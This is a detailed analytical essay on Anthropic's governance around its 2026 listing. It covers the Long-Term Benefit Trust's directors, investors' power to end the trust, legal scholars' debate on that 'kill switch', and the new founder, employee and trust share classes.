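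There is no public evidence that the delay changed any particular decision, but the delay does suggest that the trustees did not think having a majority in place was urgent. They may have trusted the existing directors or been reluctant to force a change on management, and the late appointments are consistent with either explanation.

### The same duties for every director

All directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty, and the same duty to balance profit against the public interest, no matter who elected them. Preferred stockholders elected Razavi, but she may not put Spark Capital's interests ahead of Anthropic's, and Hastings may not vote for a delay just because the trustees asked him to.

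TheWrap wrote in 2023 that directors would have responsibilities to stockholders but would not easily forget who had nominated them and why. This gives the trust influence over the directors it chooses, but they remain free to disagree with it.

The balancing duty is loose enough that two directors can vote opposite ways and both comply. In a dispute over an extra month of testing, one director could conclude that a small reduction in the risk of a serious accident was worth losing a customer. Another could decide that the existing tests were enough and that the lost revenue would weaken Anthropic's safety research. The trust's choice of directors can change the judgment applied to such a vote.

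### What their careers suggest

All four people the trust has elected came from senior positions in business. According to Anthropic, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. He played a key role in taking General Motors public, and he joined Anthropic's board about four months before it filed confidentially for its own listing. His experience was clearly useful to a company preparing to sell shares, which suggests that the trust chose him at least partly for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

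None of the four had made a career in AI safety. Muehlhauser, whom the early investors had elected, had worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has funded a lot of research on AI risk. The trust filled his seat with the co-founder of a streaming company. The board still has Dario Amodei, who has worked on AI safety for years and knows the most about the risks, but the other directors are supposed to check his decisions.

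Narasimhan's career looks the most relevant to a conflict between safety and revenue. He is a physician and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Drug companies routinely spend years and large sums on trials before they can sell a product, and they abandon many drugs in the process. A director used to this might be less alarmed by a month's delay than a software executive would be, and quicker to ask who had checked the company's test results.

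But regulators require drug companies to run those trials, so his experience does not show what he would do if waiting were voluntary and a competitor was about to release a similar model. He also used to chair the American drug industry's main lobbying group and remains on its board. Someone could just as easily cite this as evidence that he would side with commercial interests.

The other directors' careers are also better evidence that they understand large organizations than of how they would vote. Hastings and Kreps built companies by moving quickly, which might make them impatient with delay, but founders are also used to ignoring investors who want quick returns. Liddell's years in finance might make him protective of revenue or unusually alert to rare, very expensive mistakes.

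The trust's own description of its aims is not much more specific. When Narasimhan joined, Shah said the trust's role was to appoint directors who would ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". The trustees would probably have described the job differently if they wanted directors to put safety first in every dispute.

Unlike the trustees, the directors they elect can own stock, and all three who remained in November 2026 did. Financial Express gives their holdings before the offering. The values below use the offering price of $83 a share.

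| Director | Shares | Value at $83 | Loss if the price fell 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | About $0.8 million | About $78,000 |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | About $0.8 million | About $78,000 |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | About $14.6 million | About $1.5 million |
| Dario Amodei | 240,637,980 | About $20 billion | About $2 billion |

Narasimhan holds most of his shares through a company he controls. Liddell and his wife said they were interested in buying up to $3 million more in the offering. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth. Money in the fund can only go to charity, but the fund's value affects how much Hastings can give away.

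A decision that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would matter little financially to Hastings, a billionaire who could easily afford to lose his entire stake. Narasimhan has more to lose, but less than a thousandth of what Dario Amodei does. If these directors refused to delay a profitable model, their own shares would be a weak explanation. It would be more plausible that the executives had persuaded them or that they thought the delay was a mistake.

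## The dispute in 2026 over investors' power to end the trust

The trustees own no stock, but they have a reason to choose directors whom investors like, because a large enough majority of stockholders can take the trustees' power away. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, called the stockholders' power a "kill switch" and argued that it makes Anthropic's arrangement less dangerous than OpenAI's. They published in May, a month before Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, so they did not know the listing's terms.

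### Boards that do too much

Most legal critics of boards with a public mission expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with stock all want the company to grow, and directors with nothing at stake eventually stop resisting them. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they worry more that such directors may do too much.

They studied companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors, decide how much profit to give up. They found only three where the mission clashed sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

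When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the company's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The board had hurt investors and brought about the sales it wanted to stop, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

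Gioino (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That is far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, though a large company's share price can fall for many reasons in half a year.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, which was apparently partly over safety. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors. After Altman returned, the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start competing companies.

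Two failures among three companies are weak evidence, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if its board had done nothing. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case shows that an arrangement can be unstable even after 20 quiet years.

The Ben & Jerry's case also shows that guardians can lose power without a provision that lets investors end their role. CFO Brew (2026) reported in January that Magnum, which now owns Ben & Jerry's, had trimmed the independent board after declaring its chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to serve. Co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of dismantling the board.

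### Why Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, can veto its safety decisions, and has a mission that does not include making money for investors. Fried and Reiter think a conflict with investors is less likely at Anthropic because its trustees and directors may weigh profit in every decision, and because the trust has less power than OpenAI's foundation. The trust elects only a majority of the board and cannot veto the company's major transactions.

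The kill switch is the most important limit on the trustees' power. The paper describes it as the ability of a supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent "and thus (presumably) fire" the trustees and the directors they chose. In a summary eight days later, Fried and Reiter dropped the "presumably" and wrote that a supermajority can end the trust and remove those directors.

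Removing the directors would probably take a second step. New trustees could remove them by voting the Class T stock. If stockholders abolished that stock instead, they would have to remove the directors themselves or wait for the next election.

The evidence that investors can end the trust on their own is Morley and colleagues' 2023 essay. Fried and Reiter call the required supermajority "unspecified", although Stein-Perlman had published the charter's percentages two years earlier. They also do not discuss the 75% board vote he found, which might let the trust's directors block investors from ending it. Whether that vote is required depends on the Trust Agreement, which Fried and Reiter had not seen either.

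A rule in the 2026 charter stops investors from outvoting the trust by enlarging the board. Anthropic cannot change the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless it is adding seats and the trust elects at least half of the new ones. The trust elects four of the seven directors, so it would keep a lead of at least one seat however many Anthropic added this way. If Anthropic added two, for example, the trust would elect at least five of nine.

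Fried and Reiter's list of directors is less reliable. It counts Daniela Amodei among the four directors the trust had elected by April 2026 and Chris Liddell among those elected by common stockholders, while loops had listed them the other way around in October. If Fried and Reiter were right, the majority elected by the trust that spring included a co-founder who was also the company's president.

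When Fried and Reiter call an arrangement better, they mean that it is less likely to harm investors and defeat its own purpose, not that it protects the public better. They say that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society", and that they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove.

Some expected a stock market listing to make it easier for investors to end the trust. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders seemed to own a little under 2% of the company in February 2026, and issuing new shares would reduce those stakes. Together the founders held about 13% of the company, which was probably more than 15% of the votes because Google and others held non-voting stock. They could probably have blocked the 85% vote needed to end the trust, but perhaps not after much more dilution. In October, Anthropic's listing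 plan removed this risk by giving the founders' company a majority of the general votes.

Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was still untested. He said other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years, and that needing the agreement of the trust or its directors could slow a fast-moving business.

### Money, computing power and founders

Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, is among those who expect guardians to do too little. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he devotes one sentence to the failsafe, saying that it somewhat limits the trust's independence. He thinks the right to elect directors often matters less than who controls what the company needs to survive.

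Some investors and founders can influence a company without a stockholder vote. Venture capital firms provide money in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to satisfy them before the next round. Large technology companies can supply both money and computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave.

Weiss gives an example of how this could affect directors who care only about society. An investor threatens to withhold all funding unless the company releases its first product immediately. Without the funding, the company would close. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society but take time to build. If the company closes, the product's value to society is zero.

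| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Release nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release (5) | Refuse, and the company closes (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release (15) | Release without the feature (5) | 10 |

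In the last row, the directors give in because an imperfect product is better for society than none. An outsider could mistake their decision for greed or weakness, but it is the best choice available to them.

Weiss doubts that governments can rely on such boards to protect the public, as do Fried and Reiter. Weiss also recognizes that guardians can intervene too much. They usually know less about the technology than the founders, so they may block a safe product because they distrust the people who say it is safe.

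Fried and Reiter treat Altman's return as a warning about directors whom investors could not remove, while Weiss treats it as a sign that formal control may count for little against investors and staff. Both can be true, because OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman but could not prevent his return. The two accounts have different implications for Anthropic, though. If Weiss is right, investors would rarely need the override, because they could get most of what they wanted by threatening to withhold money.

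### How the override could work without a vote

Fried and Reiter assume that fear of the switch will deter the trust's directors from pushing the mission far beyond what most stockholders accept. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, he expects that "the guardians will back off".

The trustees could feel this pressure when they fill an empty board seat. Suppose one candidate would vote to delay a profitable model until outside testers had finished with it, while the other would probably defer to the executives. If the trustees think the first candidate might provoke investors into ending the trust, they may choose the second, and the board then approves the release without an argument. This could happen without any investor making a threat, and outsiders would not learn that the trustees preferred the first candidate.

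Weiss's example can show how strong this pressure would be if investors threatened to end the trust instead of withholding money. The safety feature is still worth 10 to society, and the trustees decide whether to insist on it. If they insist and investors do nothing, society gains that 10. If investors end the trust, the product is released without the feature, and society also loses whatever good the trust might have done later.

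Let *p* be the chance that investors would use the override and *F* the value of the trust's future work. The trustees should insist only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *p* × *F*. This means the chance of an override must be below one half if *F* is 10, below one fifth if *F* is 40, and below one tenth if *F* is 90.

Trustees who think their future work is very important therefore have the most reason to give in now. They can tell themselves they are saving their power for a more serious case, then reason the same way when that case comes.

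The override would also be a worse threat than the loss of funding in one respect. In Weiss's second row, directors who refuse at least stop a harmful product, because the company closes. If the trustees lose their power, the new directors can release the product the next day.

A defeat would still have some value, because employees, customers and governments would learn about a safety dispute if investors had to end the trust publicly in the middle of it. Trustees willing to lose this way are harder to frighten, and investors who know this have more reason to compromise.

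It is very hard to tell from outside whether any of this is happening. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, including its youth, the people involved and the deterrent effect of the switch. They say they do not know which is right, but are confident that the switch makes a crisis much less likely. The trust may have chosen four senior business figures as directors to reassure investors, or simply because the trustees thought such people made good directors.

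### Whether the threat is credible

The override can only intimidate trustees who believe that investors might use it. Investors would use it only if enough of them agreed, were able to organize, and expected to gain more than they would lose.

Fried and Reiter think a supermajority is unlikely to oppose the trust's directors when humanity is really in danger. They expect investors to act when the directors seem unreasonable and the public would not object much to their removal. This is plausible for an obvious catastrophe, which would hurt investors too, but less convincing for a risk that is uncertain or falls mainly on other people. If testers think a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster, investors may sincerely believe that the directors are being unreasonable.

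Under the published thresholds, investors could not have ended the trust without the founders before the listing, although Gioino's headline says that Wall Street can veto Anthropic's safety mission. The trustees therefore had more to fear from a dispute in which the founders and investors were on the same side, such as one over a delay that executives think is unnecessary.

A private company has few large investors, and they usually know one another, so a few phone calls might show whether a proposal to end the trust had enough votes. A public company's stock is spread among many more people, and many small investors never vote. If holders of 16% of the votes ignored the proposal, it could not reach 85% even if everyone else supported it.

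A listing could therefore make the override harder to use even as it reduced the founders' stakes. Fried and Reiter mention only the smaller stakes. However, a large investor could influence the trustees without counting votes, by telling them that other investors were unhappy. The trustees would have to guess whether the investor was bluffing.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In a hypothetical case, a delayed model would cost the company 1% of that value, or about $10 billion, while a fight over the trust would drive away researchers and customers worth 5%, or about $48 billion. Ending the trust over one delay would then be foolish, but it could make sense if investors expected a similar delay every year for a decade.

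An override might do the most damage by driving employees away. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave in 2023, but they were supporting their chief executive against the board. An override at Anthropic could provoke a similar revolt if the founders opposed it. If they supported it, many employees might accept their judgment, and the damage would be much smaller.

Anthropic's reputation for safety is worth a lot of money, and Fried and Reiter think that fear of public criticism or government intervention could keep investors from ending the trust. This restraint is weaker than it looks, because investors valued Anthropic much higher in May 2026 than in February, when it dropped its promise to pause development.

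Lawsuits would probably matter least. Stockholders who use a right in the company's documents have a strong defense, though the trustees could argue that a vote had not met the requirements. Weiss notes that start-up investors rarely sue founders, because they want other founders to accept their money. Funds that buy shares on an exchange have less reason to care what founders think of them. Fried and Reiter also consider the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust Agreement in court much less important than the kill switch.

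So the threat is weak when the dispute is about one decision or when the founders support the trust. It is much stronger when the founders side with investors and both expect the trust to keep getting in their way. Trustees would have the most to fear if they chose a series of directors willing to say no.

### An activist who buys votes

A reader of Stein-Perlman's 2024 post imagined a more aggressive use of the override, in which an activist fund would buy enough stock to reach the supermajority, replace the management and sell at a higher price.

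Buying the votes outright would be almost impossible. At a valuation of $965 billion, and if 70% of the shares carry votes, 85% of the votes would cost about $574 billion before the purchases raised the share price. The activist would more likely buy a smaller stake and persuade other investors.

| Share of votes the activist buys | Cost | Share of the remaining votes it still needs |
|---|---|---|
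| 5% | $34 billion | 84% |
| 20% | $135 billion | 81% |
| 50% | $338 billion | 70% |

An activist with half of the votes would still need most of the other half to end the trust. If stockholders who would never end it held 16% of the votes, the activist could not buy enough votes to do so. A vote by blocs would not help the activist much either, because it would still require the support of the founders, whose shares leave their bloc once sold.

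While Anthropic was private, the activist also needed the board's approval to buy shares. A listing removes that barrier, but American securities rules generally require an investor who buys more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock to disclose the purchase within days, along with any plan to influence control. That would give the trustees and the founders time to look for allies.

In the reader's scenario, an activist who needs the founders' votes to end the trust also cannot easily use the victory to dismiss them. Success is more likely if the activist wants to keep the management and remove only the trustees, and an executive tired of arguing with the trust's directors might welcome the help.

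The defense is weaker against a slow change in who owns the stock. Employees who support the trust may sell their shares to funds that care only about the share price. Founders may sell too. If the seven founders had equal stakes and six sold everything, the last one could approve a change for the whole bloc.

The activist might profit without ending the trust. If ending it raised the share price by 10%, a 5% stake would gain about $3.4 billion. Other investors would gain in proportion without doing anything, which gives them a reason to support the campaign. The trustees might settle by electing a director the activist found acceptable, much as ordinary companies often offer activists a board seat to end a fight. The activist could then sell at a profit, with the trust, the thresholds and the charter unchanged.

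### The case for keeping an override

Fried and Reiter's strongest argument for an override is that nobody can measure how well trustees serve humanity, so a company cannot pay them for doing it well or easily show that they have done it badly. This holds even if investors are no wiser than trustees. Fried also told Gioino that a company must design its governance for people who may be less "congenial" than those in charge now. Anthropic cannot know who its trustees will be in 20 years, just as Unilever in 2000 could hardly have predicted the dispute of 2021.

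Bad trustees could also damage the mission. If they stopped Anthropic from releasing a model that was safe enough, less careful companies might take its customers and hire its researchers. Weiss's argument about knowledge makes this more worrying, because the trustees lack technical experience in AI safety. Without an override, the other stockholders could do little, and the company could lose a position that took years to build.

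An orderly way to remove the trustees might also be better than the alternatives, since a vote that needs 85% is at least harder to win than a campaign of threats. OpenAI's investors and staff forced its directors out within days, with no required majority and little time for anyone to think. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's board without the consent of the people it was meant to protect.

Weiss argues that investors who give up control normally ask for something in return, such as a lower share price, and that some invest elsewhere. He thinks most start-ups could not afford this. On that view, a trust that investors could never remove might have left Anthropic without the money to build advanced models, and the trust would then have had very little to govern.

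Weiss takes the size of Anthropic's early funding rounds as a sign of unusual bargaining power for a start-up. Its $450 million round in 2023 was 18 times the median for that stage in the figures he cites, and its first two rounds were also more than ten times the median. OpenAI had raised billions from Microsoft under a structure that gave investors no kill switch, so some investors were willing to accept more risk than Anthropic asked of them. But as OpenAI needed more money, its investors became more demanding. Weiss cites a report that a $6.6 billion round in 2024 depended on the company changing its structure and removing its cap on investors' profits.

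Anthropic therefore could probably have raised money in 2023 without the override, though perhaps less of it or at a lower price. The override may have mattered more later, when the company needed tens of billions of dollars and its investors could have demanded that it rewrite the trust. Neither Anthropic nor its investors have said what they asked for in those negotiations, so the claim that the money depended on the override is a reasonable guess.

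These arguments make a good case for some way to remove the trustees. They are less persuasive about letting stockholders do it in a single vote, for any reason. Fried and Reiter compare Anthropic's provision with having none, and do not consider a more limited version. Anthropic could, for example, require two votes a year apart. Investors could still remove bad trustees, but an activist would have to hold its shares for a year, and employees and governments would have time to respond. The drawback is that bad trustees would stay for another year, which could be very harmful in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

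## The 2026 listing plan: founders, employees and the trust

Anthropic redesigned its voting stock for the listing. Outside investors lost their own seat on the board, the seven co-founders gained a majority of ordinary stockholder votes, and employees received a class of stock with a few votes of its own. The trust kept its right to elect most of the directors, but the plan changed who could take that right away.

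### The September charter

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. loops read the new version and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allows the Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agree.

This partly resolves what puzzled Stein-Perlman about the conversion clause in 2024. On loops's reading, he was right that the trust must agree, but the stockholders must agree too, so trustees who had lost interest, or whom the executives had won over, could not give up their votes without the stockholders.

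loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the Trust Agreement, as Stein-Perlman had suspected, and that the agreement presumably lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. That is an inference from what the charter lacks. If it is right, stockholders could use the failsafe without waiting for the board to propose a charter amendment.

loops also found a sign that the trust is itself a party to the unpublished Voting Agreement, which could then bind it to choose directors in certain ways. The charter exempts the trust's "entry into the Voting Agreement" from its limits on transferring Class T stock. Agreements like this usually end when a start-up lists its shares. If this one did, it can no longer direct the trustees' votes.

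loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter once more just before the offering closed, and thought that amendment would be much more interesting.

### From the first reports to the first day of trading

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed a plan to give the founders stock with extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had before. Two people familiar with the matter said the new stock would help insulate Dario Amodei and the other co-founders from outside stockholders. In late September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) added that employees would get a special class of stock to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

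Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26 and revised it in early November. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the revision added third-quarter results and put the company's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. The founders' 50.1% appears in the first filing and in accounts of both the revision and the final prospectus, so investors evidently did not bargain it down.

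Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, and trading began the next day. The offering covered 980 million shares, about 956 million of them new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

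An offering closes when the underwriters pay for the shares and receive them, usually a day or two after trading begins. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share immediately before the closing and to authorize the employees' stock at the closing. A failed closing after a sale of this size would have been widely reported, so the charter described in the final prospectus had almost certainly replaced the September one by December 2026.

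### Five classes of common stock

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share on general matters | Yes | Public investors, founders and other stockholders |
| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly strategic business partners |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other vote | None | The trust (one share) |
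| F | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None | Founder LLC (one share) |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

Anthropic offered only Class A to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compared the design with that of the New York Times. The comparison with Zuckerberg fits Class F, since his shares in Meta carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes. The New York Times Company's structure is closer to Class T, because one class of its stock, held mostly by a family trust, elects most of the board. That family has a financial interest in the newspaper, whereas Anthropic's trustees may not have one in Anthropic.

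All five classes are common stock. When a start-up lists, preferred stock normally converts into common stock, and its holders lose their special rights. At Anthropic, those rights included a director of their own, Yasmin Razavi, and the Series A investors' separate vote on changes to the trust. Stockholders now elect the other three directors in a general vote, where Founder LLC has the majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the trust and Founder LLC can together elect the entire board.

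This slightly changes the balance of votes on the board. Before the listing, a dispute between the trust's directors and the two Amodeis could have depended on the vote of Razavi, who owed her seat to investors. Whoever holds that seat after the next election will owe it to the founders. The trust's four seats still outnumber the founders' three when all are filled.

Amazon and Google, the company's largest nonvoting business partners, presumably hold Class N stock. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of votes will gradually grow as the partners sell. These sales won't reduce Founder LLC's 50.1%, but they will dilute everyone else's votes, including those of employees who own Class A shares.

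### How the founders vote their share

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the Class F share's votes adjust on each voting date to equal 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion without the founders buying anything.

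The founders' voting power therefore depends very little on their financial stake. Their Class A holdings on September 30, as listed by Financial Express and including certain stock options, total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9% of the company at its offering valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A founder who sold most of their shares could apparently still help direct the Class F share as long as they remained an eligible member of Founder LLC. At Meta, Zuckerberg would lose votes as he sold, because his extra votes are attached to shares that are worth money.

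Each of the seven continuing founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Any four founders can normally direct the whole 50.1%, and together they own a little over 5% of the company. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, but Libnanews does not list them.

If no majority agrees, Founder LLC generally votes the Class F share in proportion to the Class A votes, provided enough Class A stockholders take part. If 60% of the Class A votes favor a proposal and 40% oppose it, Founder LLC's votes split the same way, and the proposal gets 60% overall, as it would without the Class F share.

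Both Financial Express and Popular AI refer to "continuing" founders, which suggests that a founder who leaves the company loses the vote. If the seven founders split four to three over a proposal and one of the four resigned in protest, the vote would be tied three to three and public investors would decide it. If two of the four resigned, the other side would win three to two. A founder who disagrees with the others about safety would therefore have a strong reason to stay.

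### When the founders' share ends

According to Libnanews, the process of ending the Class F share starts once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, subject to conditions in the prospectus. Anthropic takes the share back for no payment 450 days later, about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

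With three eligible founders left, any two could direct a majority of the general votes. In the following year and a half, at most two eligible founders would remain. Depending on the conditions for that period, one or two people could have more influence over general votes than all public investors combined.

After the Class F share ends, the Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Standard reported that the board will have three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, so stockholders will elect only about a third of the directors each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to stockholders.

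Staggered terms slow down a takeover. If a board of seven were divided into groups of two, two and three, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A votes would need two annual elections to win four seats, and would normally need cause to remove directors before their terms ended. But the buyer cannot win a majority while the trust still elects four directors, so staggered terms matter much more if the Class T share has ended too.

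The Standard quotes Anthropic as saying the provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but those rules leave directors so much latitude that they offer little protection.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and to be subordinate to them until then. He seems right about what happens after they leave, at least for board elections. Without a founders' majority, the three other seats would depend on a large and scattered group of investors, and the trust would be the only stockholder able to elect a majority of the board. It would still have to find directors willing to use that majority.

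### Why the trust makes Anthropic a "controlled company"

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, which satisfies the test even though it has no vote on the other three.

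Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from having a majority of independent directors and lets insiders sit on their executive pay and nominating committees. These companies must still have an independent audit committee. The Standard reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chairperson, on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

The Trust, which Anthropic set up to be independent of management, is therefore the reason the president can sit on a committee that Nasdaq would otherwise reserve for independent directors. The practical effect is probably modest. The trustees choose the Class T directors themselves, so her seat gives her more influence over the candidates for the other three seats, which the founders can already decide by vote. Her seat may matter more in the committee's other work. Governance committees often review directors'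 performance and suggest changes to the company's rules, so the president could help review the record of a director who wanted to question her.

Anthropic could have declined to use the exemption. The trust's purpose did not require using it, and the founders would have given up very little by accepting an independent committee, because they would still have controlled the votes for the three seats.

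### Who can now change or end Class T

The founders' 50.1% is not enough by itself to amend the Class T share's terms. Libnanews reports that amending them is subject to conditions separate from the general vote, but does not specify those conditions. Delaware's default rule of a separate class vote also suggests that 50.1% would not be enough, unless the charter ends the trust's power when enough other stockholders vote to end it.

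Mowshowitz, who read the registration statement closely in the days after Anthropic filed it, wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, they can do so without the trustees' consent, but the founders cannot act alone, and public investors would need the founders' support.

Disclosures about Class E by Anthropic and others support him. Anthropic gave employees votes only on "certain limited matters", and creating a class of stock for this would have little point unless some of those matters were important. Popular AI describes them as specified protections, and the trust's powers are an obvious candidate. The company also excluded the co-founders from Class E, which makes sense if employee approval is meant to check the founders, who would otherwise vote twice.

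Business Standard's description of the stock as a tie-breaker fits Mowshowitz's summary less well, because a tie-breaking vote decides between two sides that disagree, while Mowshowitz describes two groups acting together. Business Standard reported the plan a month before the filing, so the plan may have changed, or the newspaper may have used the word loosely. It is also unclear from Mowshowitz's summary how many employees must agree, or whether the change would need the approval of Class A holders or directors.

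The possible routes can be compared as follows.

| Route | Who must agree | Must the trust consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Converting Class T to ordinary common stock, under the September charter | The trust and supermajorities of several classes | Yes |
| Amending the charter, under Delaware's default rules | The board, a majority of all general votes, and Class T voting separately | Yes |
| Overruling the trust under the listing plan, as Mowshowitz reads it | The founders and the employees, and possibly others | No |
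| Changing the Trust Agreement, as Anthropic's lawyers described it in 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders | No |

The third and fourth rows may describe the same power. Anthropic could have rewritten the old failsafe for a listed company by naming the founders and employees as the stockholders whose approval counts. Or it could have added a new override to the charter and kept the old one in the Trust Agreement, leaving the trustees subject to both.

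The Trust Agreement would show the exact vote stockholders need to amend the Trust. American securities rules require a company to attach its charter, its bylaws and any important contracts outside the ordinary course of business to a registration statement. loops had urged Anthropic to publish both the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement, and thought the listing might make them public. Neither Libnanews nor The Standard mentions the Trust Agreement in its account of the filings. If Anthropic attached it, anyone can look up the required vote on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website. Otherwise people who buy the stock on Nasdaq do not know how easily the trustees can be replaced, although the trustees, the company and a few large stockholders do.

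An amendment may also need the board's approval. If the listing charter kept the 2024 rule that 75% of the directors must approve changes to Class T, the trust's directors could block an amendment, with or without a vacancy. If it dropped that rule, an ordinary majority would be enough. The trust apparently still had not filled one board seat in November, and while that seat was empty the board could split three to three. The chief executive's tie-break, if it survived the listing, might then let the founders' side propose an amendment that the trust's directors all opposed.

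A merger might also remove the trust's rights. Delaware courts have let companies use a merger to remove rights that an amendment could remove only with a separate class vote, unless the charter expressly covers mergers. The founders' 50.1% would normally be enough to approve a merger once it reached the stockholders. But the board must approve it first, and the trust's directors could refuse if all four of its seats were filled, which gives the trustees another reason not to leave a seat empty.

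### What the founders' share does to an 85% test

Anthropic may have kept the old 85% requirement for a general vote to change the trust. If so, the Class F share would completely change what that requirement means.

If the 85% counts the Class F share, Founder LLC has 50.1 of every 100 votes, and the founders could block any change alone because the other stockholders have only 49.9. To pass a change, the founders would need another 34.9 votes, which is about 70% of the Class A votes.

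The founders would need fewer votes from outsiders because they own Class A shares themselves. If a fifth of the company's shares carry no vote, the founders have about 12% of the Class A votes. Together with the Class F share, that gives them about 56 votes in 100, and they would then need about 66% of the remaining Class A votes.

| Rule for changing the trust | Can the founders block a change alone? | What they need to pass one |
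|---|---|---|
| 85% of all general votes, Class F included | Yes | About 66% of the other Class A votes |
| 85% of Class A votes only | No, they need allies with slightly over 3% | About 83% of the other Class A votes |
| Separate approval by the founders and by Class E | Yes | The required share of the employees' votes |

The second rule would be the hardest for the founders to use, but it would take away their veto, because the other stockholders would have 88% of the Class A votes and would need only 85%. Those stockholders would have to cast almost all of their votes in favor, though, and many owners of a listed company's stock never vote.

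Absent voters matter under the first rule too. If the holders of a quarter of the Class A shares don't vote, and the founders vote only the Class F share, about 93% of the other votes cast would have to be in favor. An executive who wanted to change the trust would find it much easier to organize employees than millions of public investors, so the third rule, the one closest to Mowshowitz's reading, would probably be the easiest for the founders to meet.

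Under an 85% rule, a deadlock among the founders would protect the trust. If they could not reach a majority, the Class F share would follow the Class A votes, so a change would need at least 85% support among the Class A votes. Under separate approval, a deadlock would be riskier, because public investors might then decide the founders' vote as well as their own. That risk depends on whether the deadlock rule applies to such votes.

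### Investors and founders, before and after

The trust is safer from investors than it was, because new shares no longer dilute the founders' votes. An activist who buys a large part of the Class A stock will still face a majority of general votes that they cannot buy. UA.News reports that Anthropic warned investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer, or an attempt to remove directors by a stockholder vote.

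Class F does not stop investors from applying pressure in other ways. Anthropic needs partners for the computing power behind its $895.4 billion of commitments, and it pays its staff partly in stock, so a falling share price would hurt recruitment.

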